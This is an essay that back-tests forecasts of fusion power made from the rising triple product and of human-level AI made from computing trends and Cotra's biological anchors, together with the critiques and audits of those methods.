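In the 1950s several fusion teams reported neutrons from hot plasmas, then found that the neutrons came from small unstable regions. Britain's ZETA machine reached a triple product of only $9\times10^{14}$ in 1957. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported a temperature of 1 keV in T-3, a new kind of machine called a tokamak. Western physicists doubted the result until a British team took a laser system to Russia and measured the same temperature. Laboratories elsewhere then rushed to build tokamaks, as Wurzel recounts, and the records climbed.

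The table uses the measurements that Wurzel and Hsu collected:

| Machine | Date | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Alcator A, United States | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.9 years |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| JET, Britain | November 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| TFTR, United States | February 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 9 years |

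The data table in the paper dates the last record to 17 February 1995, though the text says 1996. Over the whole period the triple product rose almost 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years on average. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, and fusion researchers liked to show the two curves together. But the triple product's growth slowed steadily. Nearly all its advantage over chips came in the first nine years, when it was very low and small machines could still raise it.

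The record TFTR plasma had a gain of only 0.16 because its ions, at 43 keV, were too hot. Above about 20 keV, the reactivity no longer rises fast enough to make up for the extra heat the plasma loses, so the formula requires nearly three times the triple product at 43 keV that it requires at 15 keV. JET came closer to breakeven in October 1997 with a triple product of only about $4.7\times10^{20}$. It produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63, which is still the highest of any tokamak.

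JET ran two more campaigns with tritium before it closed at the end of 2023. One plasma released 59 megajoules in 2021 and another released 69 megajoules in 2023, each a record for fusion energy from a single tokamak pulse, with gains of 0.33 and 0.37. According to Wurzel and Hsu, the team designed these campaigns to hold long pulses and rehearse for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, not to set a record for gain. So tokamaks kept improving after 1997, but not on the measure that forecasters had been plotting.

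### Dates from the fusion curve

A forecaster using the method of the cost back-tests would have started from the latest record and continued the average rate of improvement since 1969 until the trend reached Wurzel's threshold of $5\times10^{21}$.

| Forecast made in | Doubling time since 1969 | Forecast year for power-plant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.9 years | 1985 |
| 1984 | 1.2 years | 1991 |
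| 1991 | 1.5 years | 1996 |
| 1995 | 1.7 years | 1999 |

Each time, the forecaster would have expected these conditions within four to seven years, and the date would then have moved back. The long record made the forecasts worse because fusion had no stable rate of improvement, whereas longer records gave better forecasts in the cost back-tests. A forecaster in 1995 who used only the data since 1984 would have got a doubling time of about four years and a date of 2005. Using only the data since 1991 would have given 2018. Both forecasts are better, but still too early.

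The Lindy rule would not have helped either. It gave the 26-year-old trend an 85% chance of lasting the four and a half years that the 1999 date required. One failure is hardly enough to refute an 85% forecast, but the record didn't rise over the next thirty years.

Growth in the triple product had clearly slowed well before 1995, which is unusual because the ceiling of an S-curve normally becomes visible late. But to foresee that progress was about to stop, a forecaster had to look at which machines were under construction. The US government approved TFTR in 1976 and European governments approved JET soon afterwards, so the records of the 1990s came from decisions made in the 1970s. By 1990 nobody was building a larger tokamak, and a new one would have taken ten years.

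### Official dates for fusion power

Some forecasts were made before there was a performance trend to extrapolate. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

The most careful forecast came from the US Energy Research and Development Administration. Its 1976 plan, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, gave a date for a demonstration power plant at each of five levels of funding:

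| Funding | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 |
| Level | Never |

In 1980 Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set a goal of a test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but nobody built either one. Oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s, and by 1997 the American budget for magnetic fusion was less than a third of its 1978 level after inflation.

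The planners were right that level funding would not produce fusion power, since the country chose that level or less and got none. Their four dates remain untested because the funding they depended on never arrived, which also makes them easy to defend. To get an actual date from the plan, a forecaster first had to predict how much the US government would spend. The planners also assumed that engineers would solve the problems of materials and fuel supply on schedule, though these were much less well understood than the plasma.

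ITER's dates are easier to score. The idea came from a meeting between Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan in 1985. Engineers finished a first design in 1998, for a machine that would ignite and start up around 2008, but governments found it too expensive and asked for one at about half the cost. The partners signed the treaty for the smaller machine in 2006. Physics World gives the later dates:

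| Schedule set in | First plasma | Deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 2016 | – |
| 2011 | 2019 | – |
| 2012 | 2020 | – |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | Replaced by research operation from 2034 | 2039 |

In early 2011 ITER was scheduled to produce its first plasma in five years, but in 2024 the start of research was still ten years away. The schedule had slipped by more than the time that had passed, so the wait grew, whereas the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away implies a constant wait.

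ITER's latest delay is smaller than it looks. In its own comparison of the two plans, ITER (2024) describes the first plasma of the 2016 plan as a brief, low-energy test of little scientific value. The new plan starts with a more complete machine and 27 months of real research. Full magnetic energy is delayed by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and operation with tritium by four. This does not excuse the earlier delays.

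ITER's problems were mostly in management and construction, not plasma physics. An independent review in 2014 found the project in a "malaise" and recommended an overhaul of its management. Covid then disrupted suppliers. Workers lowered the first section of the machine into place in May 2022 and had to lift it out 14 months later for repairs, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The director general, Pietro Barabaschi, admitted that planning had been "too optimistic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*.

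### Why the records stopped

Heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, so a larger tokamak has a longer confinement time and a higher triple product, but it also costs more. T-3's plasma ring had a radius of about one metre, JET's about three, and ITER's will be about six. A university could build the Alcators, but JET needed a group of European countries and ITER needed 35 nations. Since every record after 1984 required a machine on a new scale, the triple product could rise only when governments agreed to pay for one.

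The case for blaming budgets is strong but incomplete. Raising the triple product required a bigger machine, and governments did not fund one in the 1980s or 1990s. If ITER had been ready in 2008 and reached the $7.4\times10^{21}$ that Wurzel and Hsu list as its projected peak, the triple product would have kept up its 1984–95 pace of one doubling every four years. Reaching that value in 2039 would mean one doubling every 14 years.

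More money would not necessarily have kept the programme on time, though. ITER has cost about €22 billion and still missed every date it set before 2024. Chipmakers could keep increasing their research spending because each generation of chips paid for the next. But a tokamak with a triple product of $10^{20}$ is worth no more to an electricity company than one with $10^{16}$, so governments had to pay for all the development before anybody could buy anything. Fusion budgets fell for this reason, and a forecaster should count it as part of the technology's prospects.

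The decision to build one large machine together made things worse. Wurzel attributes the lack of new records after 2000 to the concentration of effort on ITER. This left the field dependent on a single schedule, which a bad weld could delay by years. It also fixed the technology early, so ITER's magnets use superconductors chosen in the 1990s. Newer ones can produce a much stronger field, which improves confinement in a smaller machine. Gwern's argument about alternative routes applies in reverse, because for two decades there was effectively only one.

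The fusion trend stalled even though physicists knew the technical path. In 1998 they had a detailed design for a tokamak that would pass the power-plant level, but nobody has finished building one. Chipmakers in 2001 did not know how to make 65-nanometre lines, yet they were making them six years later. The two trends differed in whether somebody would pay for the next step and could take it quickly.

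This applies only to the path to a high triple product. Engineers still do not know every step needed to build a working power station.

### Laser fusion after ignition

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, opened in 2009, and its managers planned to reach ignition by the autumn of 2012. They reached it ten years late, in December 2022, when a pellet hit with about 2 megajoules of laser light released 3.1 megajoules. That gain of 1.5 was the first above 1 in any controlled fusion experiment. In April 2025 NIF reached a gain of 4.13, releasing 8.6 megajoules.

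The triple product could not have predicted the jump in NIF's energy output. In August 2017, a NIF pellet reached a triple product of $1.7\times10^{22}$, more than three times the power-plant level, but released fusion energy equal to only 3% of the laser energy. In August 2021, another pellet released 25 times as much energy with a slightly lower triple product, $1.6\times10^{22}$. Its fuel was at 10.9 keV instead of 4.5 keV, hot enough for the helium nuclei to heat the surrounding fuel and spread the burn. The burn also blows the pellet apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time and lowers the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's triple-product series with the 2021 pellet and plot later results by gain.

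Extrapolating NIF's gain would also have given a poor date, but one that was too late. Its best gain rose from 0.008 in September 2013 to 0.031 in August 2017, doubling about every two years. At that rate, it would have reached breakeven in the middle of 2027. NIF got there more than four years earlier because the gain went from 0.09 to 0.69 in six months once the fuel began to heat itself. A milder version of this effect may occur in tokamaks near ignition. So fusion power could still rise suddenly despite a stalled triple product, if someone builds a machine that gets close enough to ignition.

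### From gain to electricity

$Q$ counts only the energy that reaches the fuel. It leaves out the energy that the lasers or heaters waste and the losses in turning heat into electricity. If the heating system delivers a fraction $\eta_h$ of the electricity it draws, and the turbines turn a fraction $\eta_e$ of the heat into electricity, a plant just powers its own heating when

$$Q = \frac{1}{\eta_e\,\eta_h} - 1$$

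If its turbines are 40% efficient and its heaters 50%, a tokamak needs a gain of 4 to power its own heaters. It needs a higher gain to also run its magnets, pumps and refrigerators and have electricity left to sell. NIF's lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules to deliver 2, so $\eta_h$ is less than 1% and the gain needed to power them is about 370, some 90 times NIF's best.

NIF's gain has doubled about every 17 months since August 2021. Extending that trend gives the required gain of 370 around 2034, but the fuel in a NIF pellet limits the gain to a little over 30, even if every nucleus fused. A milligram of deuterium and tritium contains about 340 megajoules of fusion energy, and a pellet holds about a fifth of a milligram. NIF was never meant to be efficient, and modern lasers can deliver perhaps 15% of the electricity they draw, which lowers the required gain to about 16. A laser power plant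 would need those lasers, better pellets, and about ten shots a second, running continuously, whereas NIF fires a few hundred shots a year.

ITER will not produce electricity either. Its goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds, and it may draw another 300 megawatts of electricity while it runs, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). At 40% efficiency, turbines would turn its 550 megawatts of heat into 220 megawatts of electricity. So ITER could reach a gain of 10, its goal for the past 25 years, and still use more electricity than turbines could have generated from its heat.

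The trend in the triple product from 1969 to 1995 did not measure progress on the other requirements for a fusion power plant. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call the Lawson criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion concept becomes commercial. Fast neutrons will damage the reactor's inner wall, and nobody has tested a wall material at the neutron dose it would receive in a power plant. Tritium is also scarce. It decays with a half-life of 12 years, and the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, while a plant would burn about 56 kilograms a year per gigawatt of fusion power. A plant must therefore breed its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which no machine has done at scale.

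### Fusion in late 2026

ITER is ahead of its latest schedule. Workers installed the sixth of its nine main sections in July 2026, almost six months early, according to ITER (2026). *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that they installed the seventh in November and that the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027. Workers will then weld the sections together, the step in which the first section, installed in 2022, had defects.

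Wendelstein 7-X in Germany is the largest stellarator, a machine whose twisted magnets do without the strong current that a tokamak drives through its plasma, which makes long pulses easier. Its 2017 triple product of $6.2\times10^{19}$ was about a thirteenth of TFTR's, but TFTR's plasmas lasted seconds at most. In May 2025 Wendelstein 7-X set a triple product record for pulses longer than half a minute, and sustained that level for 43 seconds. A power plant has to run for months, so duration matters at least as much as the peak triple product.

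SPARC is most likely to beat TFTR's record. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building it near Boston. SPARC's plasma ring will have less than a third of ITER's radius but more than twice the magnetic field. Its magnets use a close relative of the 1987 superconductor on AI Impacts' list of jumps, so that jump took almost forty years to reach a tokamak. Wurzel and Hsu list a density, temperature and confinement time for SPARC, dated 2027, whose product is about $6\times10^{21}$.

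In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to produce net energy with SPARC by 2025. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writes that SPARC will start operating "in coming months" and gives no date for breakeven. Shankland works for the company, but the confidence has some technical basis. SPARC's designers aim for a gain above 10, so it could fall well short and still pass breakeven, which is a gain of 1. The company has also tested 13 of the main magnets, which outside reviewers had thought the riskiest part. In August investors gave the company a further $1 billion, in the largest fusion funding round since the company's own in 2021 (World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026)). It has also applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s, according to Tyler August (2026), in *Less Than 10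 Years?*.

Helion, a company in Washington State, set the most ambitious dates. It said in 2021 that its Polaris prototype would show net electricity as soon as 2024, and later that its first power plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft by 2028. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion has weakened both goals. Polaris now only has to show that some fusion energy can become electricity. Orion will "begin initial operations" in 2028, a phrase Helion does not define, and will not reach full power before 2029 or 2030. Two physicists published papers in 2026 arguing that Helion's design would lose too much energy to work. Helion replies that it can recover the energy before the fuel cools. Nearly every other developer gives a date in the 2030s or later.

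The published triple products of four other companies are a long way from those dates. The last column compares them with the $5\times10^{21}$ that a deuterium–tritium plant needs:

| Company and machine | Year | Triple product | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak Energy, ST40 | 2022 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 800 |
| Zap Energy, FuZE | 2022 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4,000 |
| TAE Technologies, C-2W | 2021 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 22,000 |
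| General Fusion, PI3 | 2021 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 26,000 |

The comparison puts General Fusion at a disadvantage, because the company built PI3 to study a plasma before compression. TAE's figure is the most interesting for forecasting, because it is 57 times that of the company's 2017 machine, a doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would reach $5\times10^{21}$ around 2031. Tokamak performance was rising almost as fast in 1978, when the same calculation would have put tokamaks at that level in 1985.

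## AI arrival dates drawn from computing trends

Fusion researchers can calculate the triple product that a power plant needs before anybody has built one. Computing power has grown for more than a century, but AI researchers have no theory that gives the amount a machine needs to think as well as a person. Since the 1980s, several forecasters have instead estimated how much computation a human brain performs, extended the trend in computing power to that level, and read off a date for human-level AI, without knowing how anybody would write the software.

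### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the first well-known forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how fast a computer would have to run to match the retina, the part of the brain scientists understood best, and scaled the result up to the whole brain, which gave ten trillion ($10^{13}$) operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, which implies that computing per dollar doubles every 18 months. He forecast human-level AI for about 2010.

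The hardware Moravec forecast arrived early. In 2003, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that ran at about $10^{13}$ operations per second and cost around $5 million. By 2020, a $500 games console could run as fast. (Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dates a supercomputer this powerful to 2008, but by then the fastest one was a hundred times as powerful.) Moravec was about right on the pace of computing, but reaching his threshold did not bring the AI he forecast. In 2010, no program could reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs.

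In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the brain to $10^{14}$ operations per second and expected cheap computers to match it in the 2020s. That hardware forecast has also been accurate, since a graphics card with a list price of $2,000 now runs at about that speed. But he no longer expected human-level AI to arrive at the same time as the hardware. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040.

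Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection. The total is $2\times10^{16}$ calculations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's first figure. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match this by 2019, and that by 2029 a machine would pass for a person in conversation. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept the 2029 date and added 2045 as the year when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humanity.

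A $1,000 computer in 1999 performed roughly a billion operations per second, so Kurzweil's hardware forecast required about 24 doublings in twenty years. Only about 14 happened, and a $1,000 graphics card in 2019 was still about 1,500 times too slow. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu attributes the error to Kurzweil's belief that exponential growth was itself speeding up. Kurzweil had plotted points from the silicon era together with one much older point, which made the fitted curve bend upwards. Chip engineers at the time expected performance gains to slow because Dennard scaling was about to end, but Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve without considering what produced it.

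Others still fit such curves. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* reports that exponential and faster-than-exponential fits to 123 years of prices give forecasts that differ by orders of magnitude. It treats a thousandfold gain in seven years as a serious possibility, though it says nobody knows how that could happen. Consumers have not seen gains on that scale so far. Nvidia's best consumer card of 2025 gave no more arithmetic per dollar, at list price, than its best card of 2022.

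Kurzweil's predictions in general were less accurate for more distant years. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) found more than half of his 1999 predictions for 2019 strongly wrong, while an earlier assessment of those for 2009 had found about as many right as wrong. Admirers had credited him with 86% accuracy on one list of predictions, but Luu checked the same list and found 7% accuracy.

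Kurzweil's 2029 date for AI now looks much better than his date for hardware. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time, although Kurzweil had a longer and stricter test in mind. The missed hardware date mattered little because AI companies spent billions of dollars on data centres instead of limiting themselves to the $1,000 machines on which he based his forecast.

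Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took up the idea after reading Kurzweil. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially for decades, which would make learning algorithms that could use them very valuable. He thought that by the 2020s a machine could learn from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. This threshold was also easy to pass. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on hundreds of times as many words as anyone hears or reads by adulthood, but it was not human-level AI.

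Legg did at least say where the software would come from, though not what it would be. At the end of 2011 he gave 2025 as the likeliest year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his distribution. His forecast has changed little since. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can, a lower bar than matching the best experts. The forecast is unresolved but could fail within 13 months. Few other long-range forecasts of AI have come this close to their date without the forecaster moving it.

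### Cotra's six anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer would be fast enough to run something like a brain. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought that this left out the step that takes the most computation, the search for the right program. In a 2020 draft report, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. The report forecasts "transformative AI", which Cotra defines in an interview, Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of 25.

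Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Each synapse, or connection between neurons, fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. The brain has roughly a thousand synapses for every neuron, so computation inside neurons adds little to the total unless it is a thousand times as complicated as a synapse firing. Cotra assumed that a transformative model built in 2020 would have to be about ten times as large as the brain, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Cameras, for example, are still bulkier than eyes and record less detail.

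The next step is to estimate the computation needed for training. A model of a given size has a typical number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a model with more parameters needs more examples to learn from. The computation needed per example depends on how long the task takes to give feedback. A language model gets feedback after every word, a program learning the game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes to find out whether it won, and feedback on an animal's genes comes only after a lifetime. Cotra called this time the effective horizon length. Nobody could measure it for a transformative model, so she used three ranges: up to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

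She also tried comparisons that don't depend on the size of the model. One counts the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, which is $10^{24}$ operations at $10^{15}$ per second for a billion seconds. She raised this figure to about $10^{28}$ because machines had always needed more practice than people to learn a task. Another counts the computation done by every animal with neurons since the first ones evolved, assuming $10^{21}$ animals alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm, for about a billion years. A further anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

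Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives the median and the weight for each of the six:

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
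| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights, added from the top, reach half their total within the medium-horizon anchor, near $3\times10^{34}$. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$, which is between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less.

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the work. When she gave every anchor the same weight, the median date hardly changed, but the probability of arrival within five or ten years changed a lot. She also reduced the probability of the cheapest routes, reasoning that if a million dollars' worth of computing were enough, somebody would probably have done it already.

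The thresholds span about 22 orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the report but doubts, for this reason, that it should reduce anybody's uncertainty by much. Cotra answered such doubts by arguing that computation can at least be measured, while someone who extends a curve of how impressive AI seems must first decide what to plot. She had heard people argue from such curves both that AI was a couple of years away and that it was a thousand years away.

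### Growth assumed and growth measured

To turn the threshold into a date, Cotra forecast effective compute, the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Its yearly growth is the product of growth in spending, in computation per dollar and in algorithmic efficiency. She expected a rapid rise in spending until 2025. After that, spending would double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Taking two and a half years for the last of these, effective compute would grow each year by a factor of

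$$2^{1/2}\times2^{1/2.5}\times2^{1/2.5}\approx1.41\times1.32\times1.32\approx2.5$$

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result: a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, checked a later model by Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Davidson's model builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox replaced its growth rates with measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. In February 2026, Scott Alexander made the same comparison for Cotra's model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He writes that she and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it had grown 10.7-fold a year.

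To cross twelve orders of magnitude at a yearly growth factor $g$ takes $12/\log_{10}g$ years. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for twelve orders | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's rates for after 2025) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (measured, in Alexander's post) | 12 | 2032 |
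| 12-fold (measured, in Crox's post) | 11 | 2031 |

The two accounts differ on the growth rate the forecasters assumed. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model, and only a rate near that reproduces Cotra's median. Alexander's 3.6 may describe the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to jump. He also gives 3.6 for measured growth in physical computation, so he may have repeated it by mistake. Either way, the measured rate makes the forecast date at least ten years earlier.

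Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. By Alexander's figures, Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by 200%, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. She was close on spending and the price of computation, though she left out the growing length of training runs.

Cotra's source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much computation six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. The computation needed fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a fixed test but not for a model that nobody has trained. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other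 main part of her forecasting model.

Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so little was left to gain, while algorithms at the frontier were getting about three times as efficient every year. With Cotra's other long-run rates unchanged, the 16-month figure would have moved the date from 2050 to about 2044, and the threefold rate would have moved it to about 2036.

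The 2030 date that Alexander reports for the updated model reflects a lower threshold as well as faster growth. When Crox changed only the growth rates, the model's date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. When he also cut the threshold by a factor of 5,000, from $10^{36}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ operations, the date moved to late 2028. His average over a range of scenarios was 2030.

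To set the lower threshold, Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and estimated their effective compute at $10^{27}$. He then estimated how much more effective compute was needed, using Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. His threshold is therefore uncertain, like the brain-based one it replaced, but it at least starts from what existing AI can do.

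A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that Cotra's error may have come from social pressure to give a respectable date, around 2050. If she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted another assumption to keep that date. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study of algorithmic progress. The commenter pointed out that Cotra changed several other assumptions when she revised her forecast two years later, so she had room to get an earlier date. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative and more confidence in training on short tasks. Nobody can settle this argument from the outside, but she published the revision before the release of ChatGPT made early dates fashionable.

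### Yudkowsky's and nostalgebraist's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in an essay written as an invented dialogue with Moravec and his successors. He says that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first, and Yudkowsky writes that "we know almost nothing" about the third. He compares forecasting from computing trends to knowing that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, it would give no date, because nobody knows what IQ is needed now.

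His only confident claim about the required amount is that a skilled designer would need less computation than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to rely on huge numbers of slow parts working at once. A fast chip can imitate many slow parts one after another, but the reverse is not always possible. If he is right, the brain's computation is at best an upper limit on the amount needed to run a mind.

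Cotra's method partly allows for the discovery of a better route to AI. Epoch AI points out that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date by which somebody could afford it is a soft upper bound on when AI will arrive. That bound would survive the discovery of a better route, but it still depends on the brute-force approach working, which in 2020 was as unproven as the thresholds. Moravec's case supports Yudkowsky, since the computers came before 2010 without the AI.

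The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's conclusion mostly restates her assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation becomes cheap enough, someone can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to replay evolution. Cotra's model gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 with the hardware progress she assumed, and 34% if computers never got any cheaper, so cheaper hardware accounted for more than half of the probability.

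Cheaper computation has contributed much less to the growth in effective compute so far than higher spending or better algorithms. By Crox's figures, computation per dollar improved by 35% to 60% a year, which is between an eighth and a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Higher spending by companies contributed over a third, and better algorithms over two fifths. The objection could still matter later, because spending cannot multiply by two and a half every year for long. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that Cotra had based her algorithm forecast on a single paper about image classifiers, and that forecast turned out to contain the largest error.

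### Alexander's defence and the replies to it

Alexander concedes that Cotra's median was about twenty years too late by present opinion, but thinks her model's structure was sound. AI did improve mainly because companies used more effective compute, and the improvement was smooth enough to measure. The extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, so the result barely changes if he keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days. Correcting the growth figures gives a date close to what many forecasters now expect. He finds this encouraging for forecasting in general.

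He still blames Cotra for being too sure. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had explained why in advance. Cotra gave the threshold a wide distribution but used single values for the halving time of prices and for algorithmic progress, so errors in those growth rates did not widen her range of dates.

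Critics of this defence replied in 2026 that a method deserves no credit for errors that cancel. Averaging estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but Cotra's anchors are rival theories, most of which must be wrong. The evolution anchor mostly counts computation done by nematodes, which has no obvious bearing on how to train a machine. The critics see little reason to trust the other numbers from a method that produces this one. Their objection is fair against the width of her distribution but weaker against her median, which depends on the brain-sized networks.

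Alexander's critics also dispute the claim that nothing fundamental changed. Yudkowsky had expected some new method to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander finds only two kinks in the history of AI progress, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. He considers the second too small to count as a new paradigm, but his critics think it is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky expected. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much training computation as GPT-3, while GPT-5 probably used only two or three times as much as GPT-4 and was still much more capable. The growth in training computation, on which Cotra's forecast relied, therefore explains less of the recent progress than it did of progress before 2023.

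Others reply that reasoning gave a single boost worth perhaps two years of progress, and that it takes a lot of computing because the model has to repeat the computation for every question. A two-year boost hardly matters over twelve orders of magnitude, but it does matter to a forecaster trying to tell whether AI arrives in 2029 or 2031, and Cotra's model had no term for it.

Yudkowsky did better than Cotra on the date. He expected AI earlier, and in a half-serious bet accepted even odds on 2030. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. However, this argument suggests that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra forecast but not how much earlier. His objections to brain comparisons would also have applied equally to a forecast that was too early.

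### The threshold is still untested

The audit compared one forecast with measurements of its inputs. It did not check whether any amount of effective compute is enough for transformative AI. This table takes the six anchors, starts from $10^{23}$ in 2020, and gives the year in which effective compute would reach each one if growth stayed constant:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
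|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

If training compute has kept growing at the measured rate, the largest training runs have already passed the lifetime anchor. AI systems now do difficult mathematics and write much of the world's new software, but transformative AI has not arrived by Cotra's definition, because the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, to which she gave only 5% weight, but it does not test the other anchors. The calculation also assumes that growth will not slow, although companies may be unable to pay for it much beyond 2030.

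Effective compute is a doubtful unit this far out. An effective compute of $10^{29}$ means a model is as good as one trained with $10^{29}$ operations and the algorithms of 2020. Nobody has trained the 2020-style model, so nobody can check the equivalence directly. Researchers instead measure how much less computation a new algorithm needs for a task that older ones could already do, then multiply many such gains together. If the old algorithms could never have learned some of today's skills at any scale, the product has no clear meaning for those skills.

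Fast growth also brings the dates for these thresholds closer together. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are nine years apart at 3.6-fold growth a year, and five years apart at 10.7-fold. The forecast then depends less on which anchor is right, but it is also harder to tell from the actual arrival date which one was. If transformative AI came in 2031, the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors would all look about right, although the computation they require differs by a factor of 300.

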